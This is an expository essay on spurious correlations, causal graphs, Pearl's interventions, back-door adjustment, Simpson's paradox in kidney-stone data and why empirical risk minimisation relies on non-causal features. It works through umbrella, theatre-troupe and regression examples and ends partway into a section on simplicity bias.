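# Spurious correlation and causal mechanism in learned models, and why observational patterns fail under intervention

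## What a spurious correlation is and how one arises

A spurious correlation is an association between a feature and an outcome that does not come from the feature causing the outcome. The idea comes from statistics, and it is a persistent concern in machine learning because a model trained on observational data learns which things occur together, and things occur together for many reasons besides one causing the other.

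Rain, for example, wets the street and brings out umbrellas, so someone who can see only the umbrellas can still make a good guess about whether the street is wet. But handing out umbrellas on a dry morning would not make the street wet.

Suppose an engineer collects ten thousand street photographs, labels each street as wet or dry, and trains an image classifier on them. The wet or dry label is the *target*, written Y. A *feature* is anything in the picture that can serve as a clue to Y, such as falling rain, open umbrellas, or shop signs reflected in the asphalt. The *predictor* is the trained function that maps the features of a new photograph to a guess about Y. Ordinary training is called *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). It pools all the training data and chooses the predictor with the lowest average loss, where the loss is a score for how wrong each guess is. This choice does not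 depend on why a feature is correlated with the target. If umbrellas lower the average loss, the trained predictor will use them. They very likely would lower it here, because wet asphalt can be hard to tell from dark asphalt.

A *causal graph* is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it influences directly, without passing through another variable in the diagram. Here, arrows run from rain to umbrellas and the wet street, from a truck that washes the road to the wet street, and from the wet street to the reflections. The *causal parents* of the wet street are therefore rain and the truck. Its *mechanism* is the conditional distribution of wetness given those parents. The mechanism is probabilistic because a light drizzle sometimes dries before anyone takes a picture. The streaks of rain show a cause of the target, the umbrellas share a cause with it, and the reflections are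 its effect. The loss doesn't include these distinctions, so ERM uses all three simply as clues to the target.

### Where the association comes from

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they look for risk factors. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) lists the reasons a measured factor may be correlated with an outcome. The factor may affect the outcome, the outcome may affect the factor, or something else may cause both. The factor and the outcome may also both influence who gets into the study, or the correlation may be due to chance.

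The philosopher Hans Reichenbach formalized the idea of a common cause in a book published posthumously in 1956. His *common cause principle*, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020), applies when two events A and B occur together more often than they would if they were independent: P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B). Under the principle, either A causes B, B causes A, or an earlier event C causes both. If C causes both, A and B must be independent given that C occurred, and also given that it did not, and each must be more probable with C than without it. Reichenbach described this independence by saying that C *screens off* A from B. Together, these conditions entail the original correlation, so C can count as explaining it.

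Reichenbach's example is a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. Suppose the food is bad on 10% of nights, and each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill after bad food and a 10% chance otherwise. Each is then ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on 2.89% of nights, but they are both ill on 7.3%. A predictor given only the leading lady's condition can use this correlation, because the chance that the leading man is ill rises from 17% to about 43% when she is ill. Once the quality of the food is known, her condition adds no information, because his chance of illness is 80% after bad food and 10% otherwise, whether or not she is ill. The common cause principle does not determine why both fell ill on a particular night. When both are ill, the probability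 that the food was bad is about 88%, which leaves about a 12% chance that they fell ill on the same night by coincidence.

Screening off also fails easily in practice. If there are two separate common causes, holding one fixed leaves the correlation due to the other. If the common cause varies in degree, holding a yes-or-no record of it fixed will not generally remove all of the correlation. For example, in a dataset that records only "rain" or "no rain", umbrellas will still correlate with wet streets among the rainy days, because a downpour brings out more umbrellas than a drizzle and leaves more water.

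Philosophers have proposed several exceptions to the principle:

- Some events overlap. A dart that lands in a small region of the board also lands in any larger region around it, and no earlier event need screen off the one from the other.
- Some quantities are conserved. If a 2 kg brick breaks by pure chance and one piece weighs 1.2 kg, the other must weigh 0.8 kg, though nothing beforehand fixed the split.
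- Nancy Cartwright imagines a factory whose process yields a chemical with probability 0.8 and a pollutant exactly when it yields the chemical. The process causes both, yet knowing that it ran leaves them perfectly correlated. Clark Glymour's reply is that nobody can point to such a factory.
- Measurements on entangled particles in quantum mechanics are correlated at distances that rule out influence between them. Theorems exclude common causes that meet certain strong conditions of locality and independence, but not every weaker kind.

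The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats most of the everyday apparent counterexamples to Reichenbach's common cause principle as questions about its scope, not as refutations. It also reports that any classical probability model can be enlarged until every correlation in it has a formal common cause, so nobody could falsify the principle if it consisted of Reichenbach's conditions alone. The exotic exceptions hardly matter for image data, but overlap between measured quantities does. The brightness of a whole photograph is correlated with the brightness of its upper half because the whole includes the half, and it would be a mistake to look for a cause behind that correlation.

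An association can also arise because the target causes the feature, as the wet street causes the reflections. Such features are called *anti-causal*, and the symptoms of a disease are the standard example. They are very common in perception, and *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) models prediction tasks in general this way, with the labels and some unobserved factors producing the observed data. Whether such a feature is "spurious" depends on the definition. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, counts a feature as non-causal only if neither it nor the class causes the other, so reflections would not be spurious. Under the stricter test of whether the feature causes the target, both reflections and umbrellas are spurious. The stricter test is the right one for anyone who hopes to change the target by changing the feature, since painting a shine onto dry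 asphalt does not make it wet.

Selection is less intuitive because it can produce a correlation that exists only in the selected data. Griffith and colleagues illustrate this with a prestigious school that picks pupils for academic and sporting ability. In a pool of 400 applicants where half are good at their studies, half are good at sport, and the two abilities are independent, 100 have both abilities, 100 have neither, 100 are good only at their studies, and 100 are good only at sport. The school admits the 300 who have at least one ability. All 100 admitted pupils who are poor at sport are good at their studies, because they would not have been admitted otherwise. Only 100 of the 200 who are good at sport are also good at their studies. The correlation coefficient is zero among the applicants and −0.5 among the pupils, although nobody's ability has changed. A predictor trained on the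 school's records would learn that pupils who are good at sport are less likely to be good at their studies, which is true within that school.

The induced association can be positive or negative, depending on how the two traits together affect the chance of being selected, as Griffith and colleagues explain. Suppose a person with neither trait has a 10% chance of being selected and a person with one trait has a 20% chance. If a person with both has a 40% chance, so that each trait doubles the chance, the traits stay independent among those selected. If that chance is 30% instead, the traits become negatively correlated, and if it is 60%, they become positively correlated.

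Early in the pandemic, in 2020, British tests went mostly to health workers and to people ill enough for hospital. Among those tested, health workers would therefore look as if they had milder disease than others, even if heavier exposure made them sicker on average than the general public. Such findings can also be unstable, as with those on ACE inhibitors, a class of blood-pressure drugs. In data from a British symptom-tracking app, people who took the drugs were about twice as likely to report symptoms of infection, and in an earlier, smaller release of the same data the odds ratio was above four. Among users who had been tested, the estimate pointed the other way, but there was no real evidence of an association. A check in the same study showed that non-random participation was enough to explain the result.

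Selection also affects datasets of photographs. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) use a thought experiment, now the stock example in the field, in which most pictures of cows show green pasture, most pictures of camels show desert, and a network trained on them fails on a cow standing on a beach. They attribute this to selection bias, which is probably only part of the cause, since cows do spend more time on grass than on sand. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, separate correlations that already exist in the world from those that sampling creates. Waterbirds really are found near water more often than landbirds, but if only the waterbird pictures in a dataset carry a photographer's signature, that correlation exists only in the dataset. The difference matters for the remedy, because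 a larger and more careful sample would remove the correlation with the signature but not the one with water.

Spurious correlations can also arise by chance. Among a thousand features unrelated to the target, about fifty will pass a significance test at the 5% level. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of an apparent link between the phase of the moon and air pollution that disappears in a new sample.

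Correlations produced by shared time trends look like chance but do not go away with more data of the same kind. The philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out that the sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain have both risen for centuries, so years with high seas tend to be years with expensive bread. San Pedro's *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices* quotes a passage in which Sober sees no need for a common cause, since each quantity rises for its own reasons. The usual defence of Reichenbach's common cause principle is that successive years are not independent draws from one fixed distribution. This year's sea level is close to last year's, and the frequencies in such a series do not estimate any underlying probability, so the principle does not apply. But that defence may exclude too much. An actor who is ill today is likely to be ill tomorrow, so the principle would not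 apply to the theatre troupe either.

### Reading correlations off a causal graph

We can work out from the graph which variables should be correlated and which of those correlations should vanish once another variable is known. We can build the general rule from just three arrangements of three variables. The street example includes all three, provided the washing truck keeps to a timetable regardless of the weather.

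| Arrangement | Example | The outer two, middle unknown | The outer two, middle known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | rain → wet street → reflections | correlated | independent |
| Fork | umbrellas ← rain → wet street | correlated | independent |
| Collider | rain → wet street ← truck | independent | correlated |

In a collider, unlike a chain or a fork, holding the middle variable fixed creates a correlation instead of removing one. On an ordinary day, knowing whether it has rained doesn't help predict whether the truck has been past. But if the street is wet and it hasn't rained, the truck has probably been past. Selection has the same structure. Ability at sport and ability at study both affect admission, and a dataset of pupils holds admission fixed because it includes only those who were admitted.

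On a longer path, a chain or fork variable blocks the connection when it is known. A collider blocks it unless the collider or one of its effects is known. Two variables are independent, given what is known, if every path between them is blocked. A collider's effects matter in photographs because the picture may show the reflections but not the water, and seeing the reflections is enough to link rain and truck.

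Behind the rule stands the *causal Markov condition*: given its causal parents, a variable is independent of everything except its own effects, direct and indirect. For the street this means that the joint probability splits into one factor per mechanism:

P(rain, truck, umbrellas, wet, reflections) = P(rain) × P(truck) × P(umbrellas | rain) × P(wet | rain, truck) × P(reflections | wet)

If a predictor were given the exact amount of rain and whether the truck had passed, the umbrellas would not improve its prediction. A photograph seldom contains all of that information, so the umbrellas remain useful as evidence of rain. The condition is normally safe to assume only if the graph includes every common cause of any two of its variables, which is a demanding requirement for real data.

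Inferring the graph from correlations is harder. A fork and a chain in either direction imply the same pattern, so records of umbrellas, rain and wet streets fit the true graph no better than one in which umbrellas cause rain and rain wets the street. More records would not help. Only a collider implies a different pattern, and algorithms that infer causal graphs from data search for it. They also assume *faithfulness*, meaning that variables are independent only where the graph requires it and never because two influences happen to cancel. If a town grits its iciest roads, however, the effects of ice and grit may cancel, so that gritted roads have as many accidents as the rest even though grit prevents accidents.

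Using a toy grammar, Eisenstein (2022) shows in *Informativeness and Invariance* that a feature of a text can be correlated with the label even when changing the feature would not change the label, and that a feature can be uncorrelated with the label even when changing it would. He also argues that nearly every individual feature of a text will have some correlation with the label. Searching for correlated features would therefore flag almost all of them, and identifying the ones that pose a real threat requires domain knowledge.

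### Two meanings of "spurious"

The meaning of "spurious" depends on the purpose. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. In machine learning, it has become more common to define the term by stability. Arjovsky and colleagues, for example, call a correlation spurious when they do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. Bell and Wang classified 287 papers by the objections made to correlations described as spurious. The most common objection, in 126 papers, was that the correlation fails to generalise to new data. In 104 it was that the feature was irrelevant to the task, in 80 that relying on it did harm, and in 53 that a human would not use it (a paper could count under several headings). Only 12 papers used a causal definition.

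Some authors don't distinguish correlations that are not causal from correlations that change with the data. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* describes spurious correlations as coming from common causes rather than true causal relations, and says that "as a result" changes in the data distribution affect them. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain the term in their abstract by the tendency of such features to change with the data, and at the start of their second section by the principle that correlation does not imply causation. The two properties often occur together, as with the photographer's signature, but neither implies the other.

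A correlation can be stable without being causal. The height of the tide correlates with the brightness of the night because the phase of the moon governs both. Lighting a lamp on the beach would not change the tide. Still, as Bell and Wang remark, a model that predicted tides from peak night-time light might do fairly well, and the moon's cycle is not about to change.

A correlation can be causal without being stable. Suppose rain wets 95% of open streets and 5% of streets with a roof over them. In a town where 90% of the streets are open, 86% of streets are wet when it rains. In a town where only 20% are open, 23% are wet. A predictor that learned "rain, therefore wet" in the first town will do badly in the second, even though rain causes wet streets in both. Epidemiologists call the roof an *effect modifier*, and Griffith and colleagues note that effects can differ between a sample and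 a population when such modifiers are distributed differently in the two.

The two towns are different *environments*. An environment is a setting, such as a hospital, a state or a year, with its own distribution of the data. An *invariant relationship* is a conditional distribution that is the same in every environment under consideration. Here, the chance of a wet street given both rain and roof is invariant, but the chance given rain alone is not, so the predictor failed because it omitted one of the causes.

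Stability is always relative to a set of environments, and Bell and Wang complain that researchers rarely name theirs. No correlation survives every conceivable change, so without a limit on the changes, every correlation would be spurious. The causal meaning of "spurious" does not have this problem, but it is less informative about whether a predictor will work. *Spawrious* concedes that spurious features are not always harmful and that people use context as well. Griffith and colleagues go further and say that common causes and reverse causation can improve a prediction, provided new cases arise and enter the data in the same way as the old ones.

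Doctors routinely diagnose diseases from symptoms that do not cause them. Fever, for example, is a useful sign of influenza. But once the patient takes a drug to lower the fever, temperature is no longer a good guide to the infection, because it drops while the infection continues.

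## What an intervention does to an observed association

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, replacing the mechanism that normally determines it and leaving the other mechanisms unchanged. Giving a patient a drug to lower a fever, for example, is an intervention on the patient's temperature. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting X to the value x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of Y after someone sets X to x, whereas the ordinary conditional probability P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of Y among cases in which X took that value on its own.

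*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines both quantities with a *structural causal model*. The model has one function per variable, which computes the variable from its causal parents and from background factors that the model leaves unexplained. P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of Y among only the cases where the original functions give X the value x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of Y across all cases when the constant x replaces the function for X and the background factors stay the same.

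There is a shortcut whenever the joint distribution splits into one factor per mechanism, as it does for the street, because an intervention removes exactly one of those factors. The *truncated factorisation* deletes the factor of the variable that someone sets, keeps the rest, and puts x wherever X appears:

P(all other variables | do(X = x)) = the product of P(variable | its causal parents) over every variable except X, with X = x

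If a town hands out umbrellas on every street, for example, the factor P(umbrellas | rain) goes:

P(rain, truck, wet, reflections | do(umbrellas)) = P(rain) × P(truck) × P(wet | rain, truck) × P(reflections | wet)

Umbrellas no longer appear on the right-hand side, so handing them out doesn't change any other variable. Hosing down the street instead removes the term P(wet | rain, truck) but leaves P(reflections | wet) unchanged, so it produces reflections but no umbrellas.

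### The umbrella calculation

Suppose it rains 30% of the time. Umbrellas are out 80% of the time in rain and 10% of the time otherwise. The street is wet 95% of the time in rain and 10% of the time otherwise, with the washing truck folded into that last figure. Umbrellas are then out 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31% of the time, and

P(wet | umbrella) = (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.31 ≈ 0.76

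P(wet | no umbrella) = (0.3 × 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.1) / 0.69 ≈ 0.17

For the intervention, delete the umbrella factor and average over the weather:

P(wet | do(umbrella)) = 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.355

P(wet | do(no umbrella)) is also 0.355, because the calculation is the same. In the records, streets with and without umbrellas differ by 58 percentage points in their probability of being wet, but umbrellas have no effect on whether a street is wet.

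The figure of 0.76 is correct as long as nobody interferes with the umbrellas, and someone who can see only umbrellas from a window should use it. It becomes wrong once umbrellas are out for reasons unrelated to the weather.

Whether seeing and setting come apart depends on the direction of the arrows:

| Known fact | Probability in question | Someone sees the fact | Someone brings it about |
|---|---|---|---|
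| Umbrellas are out | Wet street | 0.76 | 0.355 |
| The street is wet | Rain | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| It is raining | Wet street | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The two columns agree for rain because rain has no causal parents in this graph, so rain can be correlated with the street only by affecting it.

An observed association can even have the opposite sign from the effect of an intervention. Bareinboim and colleagues construct an example in which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug raises survival among resistant patients from 70% to 100% and cuts it among everyone else from 30% to zero. Doctors cannot observe resistance, but they prescribe the drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, and in this population only resistant patients have high blood pressure. In the records, 74% of treated patients survive, against 32% of untreated ones. If everyone took the drug, 25%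 would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. Under the doctors' own practice about 44% survive, so the drug is useful as they prescribe it, but their results do not justify giving it to everyone.

All of these are *hard* interventions, which fix a variable and cut it off from its causal parents. A *soft* intervention changes the variable's mechanism, but the variable still responds to its parents. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites Eberhardt and Scheines (2007) and Korb and colleagues (2004) for the analysis of these varieties. In the factorisation, a soft intervention replaces one conditional distribution with another instead of deleting it. Suppose a shop gives away umbrellas on dry days, and people then carry them on 50% of dry occasions instead of 10%. Streets are still wet 35.5% of the time, but P(wet | umbrella) falls from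 0.76 to about 0.45. Many real policies are soft interventions. A tax on umbrellas would make them rarer in all weather, but people would still carry more of them in the rain.

### Why more records do not help

Even a very large dataset of observations would not show that umbrellas have no effect, because the true fork, in which rain causes both umbrellas and the wet street, fits the same records as a chain from umbrellas through rain to the wet street. Only the chain predicts that handing out umbrellas would make a wet street more likely. Bayes' rule converts the fork's probabilities into the chain's, which are P(umbrella) = 0.31, P(rain | umbrella) ≈ 0.774 and P(rain | no umbrella) ≈ 0.087.

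| | Fork: umbrellas ← rain → wet | Chain: umbrellas → rain → wet |
|---|---|---|
| Factors | P(rain) × P(umbrella given rain) × P(wet given rain) | P(umbrella) × P(rain given umbrella) × P(wet given rain) |
| Probability of rain, umbrella and wet street together | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.228 | 0.31 × 0.774 × 0.95 ≈ 0.228 |
| P(wet) after do(umbrella) | 0.355 | 0.76 |

The other seven combinations of the three variables match too. Readers know from outside the dataset that umbrellas do not cause rain. If the columns were labeled A, B and C, nobody could rule out that causal direction from the data.

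Bareinboim and colleagues, following Pearl, sort questions about a system into three layers: seeing (what can we infer about a disease from a symptom?), doing (will aspirin cure my headache?) and imagining (was it the aspirin that cured it?). They prove, in their *causal hierarchy theorem*, that for almost any structural causal model, complete information about one layer is not enough to answer every question at the next.

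"Almost any" has a technical meaning here. If someone drew a model at random from any smooth probability distribution over models, the probability that a lower layer determined everything at a higher one would be zero. Exceptions still exist, just as a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 could be exactly one half, though that also has probability zero. One exception is a model in which X is a fair coin flip and Y always copies X, because experiments on it would answer every question about what would have happened otherwise.

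The exceptions arise only between interventions and counterfactuals. There are none between observation and intervention, because every model has a rival with the same observational distribution and different effects. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also finds this. The proof constructs the rival according to how the variables in the true model are related. If they depend on one another, the rival can have a single hidden variable that produces all of them, so that none affects any other. If they are all independent, the rival contains an effect that does not show up in the observational data. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which half the patients recover and treatment is uncorrelated with recovery, yet treating everyone would raise recovery to three quarters. This happens because the treatment would save a quarter of the patients, but those patients never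 take it of their own accord.

The step from interventions to counterfactuals matters less for prediction, but a small example shows that an experiment can leave open what would have happened to a particular patient without treatment. Suppose one drug has no effect, and half of all patients recover with or without it. A second drug saves every patient in one half of the population and kills every patient in the other half, who would have recovered without it. A randomised trial of either drug finds 50% recovery in both arms. Yet a patient who died after taking the first drug would have died anyway, while one who died after taking the second would have recovered without it.

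A more flexible predictor can still fail under intervention. According to *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021), for almost any true model there is a causal model built from neural networks that matches the observational distribution perfectly but behaves differently under intervention. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) describes a specially constructed family of systems with n variables in which a description of constant length can be enough to answer every observational question, while the interventional answers need a number of bits that grows with n², even given infinite observational data. This is a worst case and tells us little about the typical gap between the two description lengths.

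The theorem means that the observational distribution must be combined with other information to answer a causal question. Nancy Cartwright's slogan for this is "no causes in, no causes out". Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, likewise describe the field as needing assumptions beyond those of associational analysis. Bareinboim and colleagues explicitly reject the stronger reading that observation can never answer a causal question.

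### When observation is enough

One added assumption, that there is no chain from umbrellas to rain, is enough to get the right answer of 0.355 from the same records. More generally, if the graph is known and includes every common cause of any two of its variables, the truncated factorisation gives the result of any intervention on those variables from observational data, even if the functions are unknown.

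The most common use of this result is the *back-door adjustment* formula. Let Z be a variable, or a set of variables, that satisfies two conditions. Z must contain no effect of X, and it must block every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. Such paths are the "back doors", through which X and Y can be correlated without X affecting Y. Then

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) × P(z)

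Compare this with the ordinary conditional probability:

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) × P(z | x)

The ordinary conditional probability and the adjusted one differ only in how they weight the groups. The ordinary one weights each group by its share of the cases with X = x, while the adjusted one uses its share of the whole population. For umbrellas, with rain as Z, the adjustment formula reduces to the sum that gave 0.355.

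Z can be a variable other than the common cause. In the example of the drug and the resistant patients, resistance is the common cause, but it influences the prescription only through blood pressure. Adjusting for blood pressure therefore recovers the true figures of 25% and 40%, even though nobody has measured resistance.

A real example comes from kidney stones. Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi*, compared the results of several treatments, two of which had 350 patients each. Treatment A was open surgery. Treatment B was percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole operation. They counted a treatment as successful if after three months the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm. A succeeded in 78% of patients and B in 83%. Léon Bottou's post *Confounding* breaks the same results down by the size of the stones:

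| | A: open surgery | B: keyhole operation |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery (treatment A) did better than treatment B with both small and large stones, but worse overall. This reversal is called *Simpson's paradox*. It happened because doctors tried to avoid open surgery unless the stones were very large. Three quarters of A's patients had large stones, compared with fewer than a quarter of B's, and large stones are harder to treat with either method.

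Of the 700 patients, 357 (51%) had small stones and 343 (49%) had large ones. With those weights for both treatments,

P(success | do(A)) = 0.51 × 0.931 + 0.49 × 0.730 ≈ 0.83

P(success | do(B)) = 0.51 × 0.867 + 0.49 × 0.688 ≈ 0.78

The two treatments have almost exactly swapped figures by coincidence. The result is fairly weak medical evidence, because the adjusted difference of about 5 points has a standard error of about 3.4 points and could easily be due to chance. The study also covered shockwave treatment, which had a raw success rate of 92%.

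The split table is the right one to use here because stone size influences the choice of treatment, but a finer table isn't always better. Suppose the rows instead recorded whether the patient ran a fever after the operation, with exactly the same numbers, and suppose open surgery caused many of the fevers. Fever would then be one of the ways in which open surgery does harm, and comparing only patients with the same fever status would hide that harm. If nothing else influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, the pooled figures would be the right ones and B would be the better treatment. Since the numbers are identical in both cases, choosing a table requires the causal graph, which shows whether the variable in the rows influences the choice of treatment or results from it.

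Bottou also spells out an assumption that most people make without noticing. The assumption is that a procedure's chance of success for a patient in a given condition stays the same when doctors choose procedures differently or see a different mix of patients. The adjusted figures predict what would happen if doctors chose procedures differently, so they are unreliable if that change also alters how well the operations work.

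### Hidden common causes and randomisation

The adjustment also assumes that stone size blocks every back-door path, meaning that there are no unmeasured confounders. Bottou suggests that the availability of an experienced surgeon may be one, since it could easily have affected both the choice of operation and its result. If it did, the comparison might reverse again, and the table would not show this.

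A hidden common cause can make it impossible to determine an intervention's effect from observational data, even when the causal graph is known. Bareinboim and colleagues give two models with the same observational distribution and the same graph, in which X causes Y and a hidden variable causes both. P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 5/8 in one model and 1/4 in the other. In both, half the population never has X = 1 without an intervention, so the data don't show how those people would respond to it, and the two models assign them different responses.

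Other measured variables can sometimes make up for a hidden common cause, as blood pressure did for resistance. Pearl's *do-calculus*, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(), covers the general case. If some sequence of the rules removes every do(), the resulting expression can be estimated from observational data. Otherwise, the graph and the data together don't determine the answer. But this only helps someone who knows where the hidden causes act. In most practical problems nobody can be sure they have identified them all, and experiments have contradicted carefully adjusted observational estimates.

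Randomisation removes the need to list the confounders. If a coin flip, rather than the doctors' judgement, decides who gets which operation, then treatment doesn't depend on stone size, the surgeon's experience or anything else that nobody thought to record. In terms of the adjustment formula, P(z | x) equals P(z) for every variable Z that precedes the treatment, measured or not. The raw and adjusted comparisons therefore use the same weights, so the raw comparison is already the causal one. If the London hospitals had flipped coins, about 51% of the patients in each group would have had small stones, and the pooled success rates would have favoured A if stone size was the only confounder. In a finite trial the groups still differ somewhat by chance, but ordinary standard errors allow for these differences, which, unlike confounding, shrink as the trial grows.

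Random assignment doesn't have to give each treatment equal odds. Doctors could use open surgery for 80% of large stones and 20% of small ones, as long as they choose patients at random within each size. The analysis would then need to adjust only for stone size. Even this is hard for doctors, who must sometimes withhold the treatment they think best. Bottou concedes that we can often learn much from an imperfect experiment.

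### What counts as an intervention

Random assignment does not guarantee that an intervention changes only one thing. Suppose a drug has no effect of its own, but patients who swallow a pill expect to get better, and the expectation speeds their recovery. Even if the experimenter assigns the pill by coin flip, the treated group will recover faster than a group that gets nothing. The experimenter has changed both the drug in the body and the patient's expectations, and only the expectations affect recovery. Trials give the control group a dummy pill for this reason.

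Philosophers ran into the same difficulty when they tried to define causation in terms of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses a version by Peter Menzies and Huw Price (1993), in which A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. Low atmospheric pressure, for example, moves a barometer's dial and also brings storms. Turning the dial by hand does not bring a storm, so the definition correctly excludes the dial as a cause. But if an experimenter checks the pressure and freely chooses to set the dial to match it, the dial still predicts storms. The correlation remains because the pressure influenced the choice, whether or not the choice was free.

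The philosopher James Woodward's *interventionist* account therefore defines a manipulation by its causal properties rather than by the free agent who performs it. An intervention on X with respect to Y must change X, affect Y only through X if at all, and be uncorrelated with other causes of Y. Roughly, X causes Y if some such intervention on X would change Y or its probability. Using a coin flip to decide who gets the pill and who gets a dummy meets these conditions, but the manipulation by the experimenter who consulted the pressure does not. *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (Woodward, 1997) argues that explanatory relationships are those that would in principle support interventions and that remain stable as various other things change. The intervention doesn't have to involve a human. The account concerns what would happen if something moved the moon, so the moon's gravity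 counts as a cause of the tides even though nobody can move it.

Critics complain that this is circular, since the definition of an intervention already uses the word "cause". It is circular if the aim is to explain causation to someone who has no causal concepts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia entry accepts that the account does not serve that aim. In practice the circularity is harmless. To test whether a drug cures a disease, a researcher needs to know that the coin flip determined who took the drug and could affect recovery only through the drug, but does not need to know beforehand whether the drug works.

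Cartwright raises a more serious objection to using the truncated factorisation. The formula deletes one factor and leaves the rest alone, which assumes that one mechanism can be changed without disturbing the others. Cartwright argues that many ordinary systems lack this property, called *modularity*. One of her examples is a car's carburettor, where the shape of a single chamber helps determine several of the relationships between the flows of air and fuel. An engineer who reshapes the chamber to alter one relationship alters the others too. These relationships are still causal, so the definition of causation should not require that each can be changed separately.

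Woodward and Daniel Hausman defend modularity as a condition on what counts as a distinct mechanism. If there is no way, even in principle, to disrupt one relationship while leaving another intact, the two equations describe a single mechanism that the model has wrongly divided. Adding a variable often fixes the problem. Suppose a town builds a roof over a street to keep it dry. People under the roof also close their umbrellas, so the roof changes two mechanisms. A calculation that deletes only the factor for the wet street will therefore mispredict umbrella use. If the graph includes the roof, with arrows to both the umbrellas and the wet street, the calculation for do(roof) is correct.

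This reply preserves the mathematics, but accepting it means accepting much of Cartwright's argument. Modularity has to be justified for each graph, and a good fit to the data is not enough to justify it. The expression do(dry street) is also ambiguous in practice, since a roof and a heated pavement both keep the street dry, but only the roof lets people close their umbrellas. Predicting what a real action will do requires working out everything it affects directly.

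## Why training favours features that are not causes

ERM uses any feature that improves predictions beyond what the other features allow, regardless of the direction of causation. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example simple enough to solve by hand.

### A cause and an effect in one regression

X1 is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, and the other two variables follow from it:

Y = X1 + N1

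X2 = Y + N2

N1 and N2 are independent noise, each with mean 0 and variance 1. X1 could be the rainfall on a street, Y the depth of the water, and X2 the reading of a cheap depth sensor. X1 causes the target and X2 is an effect of it. A linear predictor guesses w1·X1 + w2·X2. Its error, and the mean of the squared error, are

error = (1 − w1 − w2)·X1 + (1 − w2)·N1 − w2·N2

mean squared error = (1 − w1 − w2)² + (1 − w2)² + w2²

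The first term disappears when w1 = 1 − w2, and the sum of the other two is smallest at w2 = 1/2. Least squares therefore gives the cause and the effect a weight of 1/2 each.

| Features available | Fitted weights | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| X1 (the cause) | 1 | 1 |
| X2 (the effect) | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| Both | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.5 |

Adding the effect, X2, as a predictor halves the error, and X2 alone predicts better than the cause alone. These weights are the best even with unlimited records, so collecting more data would not shift the predictor towards the cause. The weight on X2 harms prediction only if the mechanism that produces X2 changes.

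A noisier target shifts weight from the cause to the effect. If X1 and N1 both have variance σ², the weights are 1/(σ² + 1) on the cause and σ²/(σ² + 1) on the effect. At σ² = 10, which Arjovsky and colleagues use for one of their training environments, the weight on the cause is only 0.09.

The predictor with the lowest error can even ignore the cause entirely. Suppose the dataset also has a column for N2, perhaps because a technician logs the sensor's drift. N2 is independent of Y, but X2 − N2 equals Y exactly. ERM would then put a weight of 1 on the effect X2, −1 on N2, and 0 on the only cause, and its error would be zero.

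An effect of the target stays useful for prediction even when the model has all of the target's causal parents, as long as those parents don't fully determine the target. Umbrellas, by contrast, add nothing to the prediction of a wet street once the model has all its causal parents.

The same trade-off appears in regressions with very many features. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) measures how strongly a trained model's output correlates with the label through the spurious part of the input, such as the background behind a boat. It proves a trade-off between this correlation and the test loss, which implies that using the spurious part can improve predictions on new data from the training distribution.

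### When the causal feature would be enough

In the regression, the cause leaves half of the variance of Y unexplained, so X2 can improve the prediction. In many recognition tasks, the object's own features are enough to identify it. A cow's shape distinguishes it from a camel, so a network that recognised shapes perfectly would gain nothing from also using the pasture.

A large network can usually reach near-zero training loss in many different ways. The solution it reaches depends on the *inductive bias* of the training procedure, meaning its tendency to produce some solutions rather than others. The main accounts of how this bias leads networks to rely on spurious features date from 2018 to 2020, and more than one may apply to the same dataset.

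**Simplicity bias** is the tendency of training to find simple predictors. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built artificial datasets with 50 features, each enough to predict the label perfectly. A single threshold on one feature separated the two classes, while each of the other 49 required four thresholds because the classes alternated in five bands.

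After training, they shuffled some of the features across examples, which breaks their link with the label, and checked whether the network could still separate the classes. They scored this by AUC, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the AUC to 0.5, while shuffling all the complex features left it at 1.0, even when there were 249 of them. The networks did learn the complex features when the simple one was missing.

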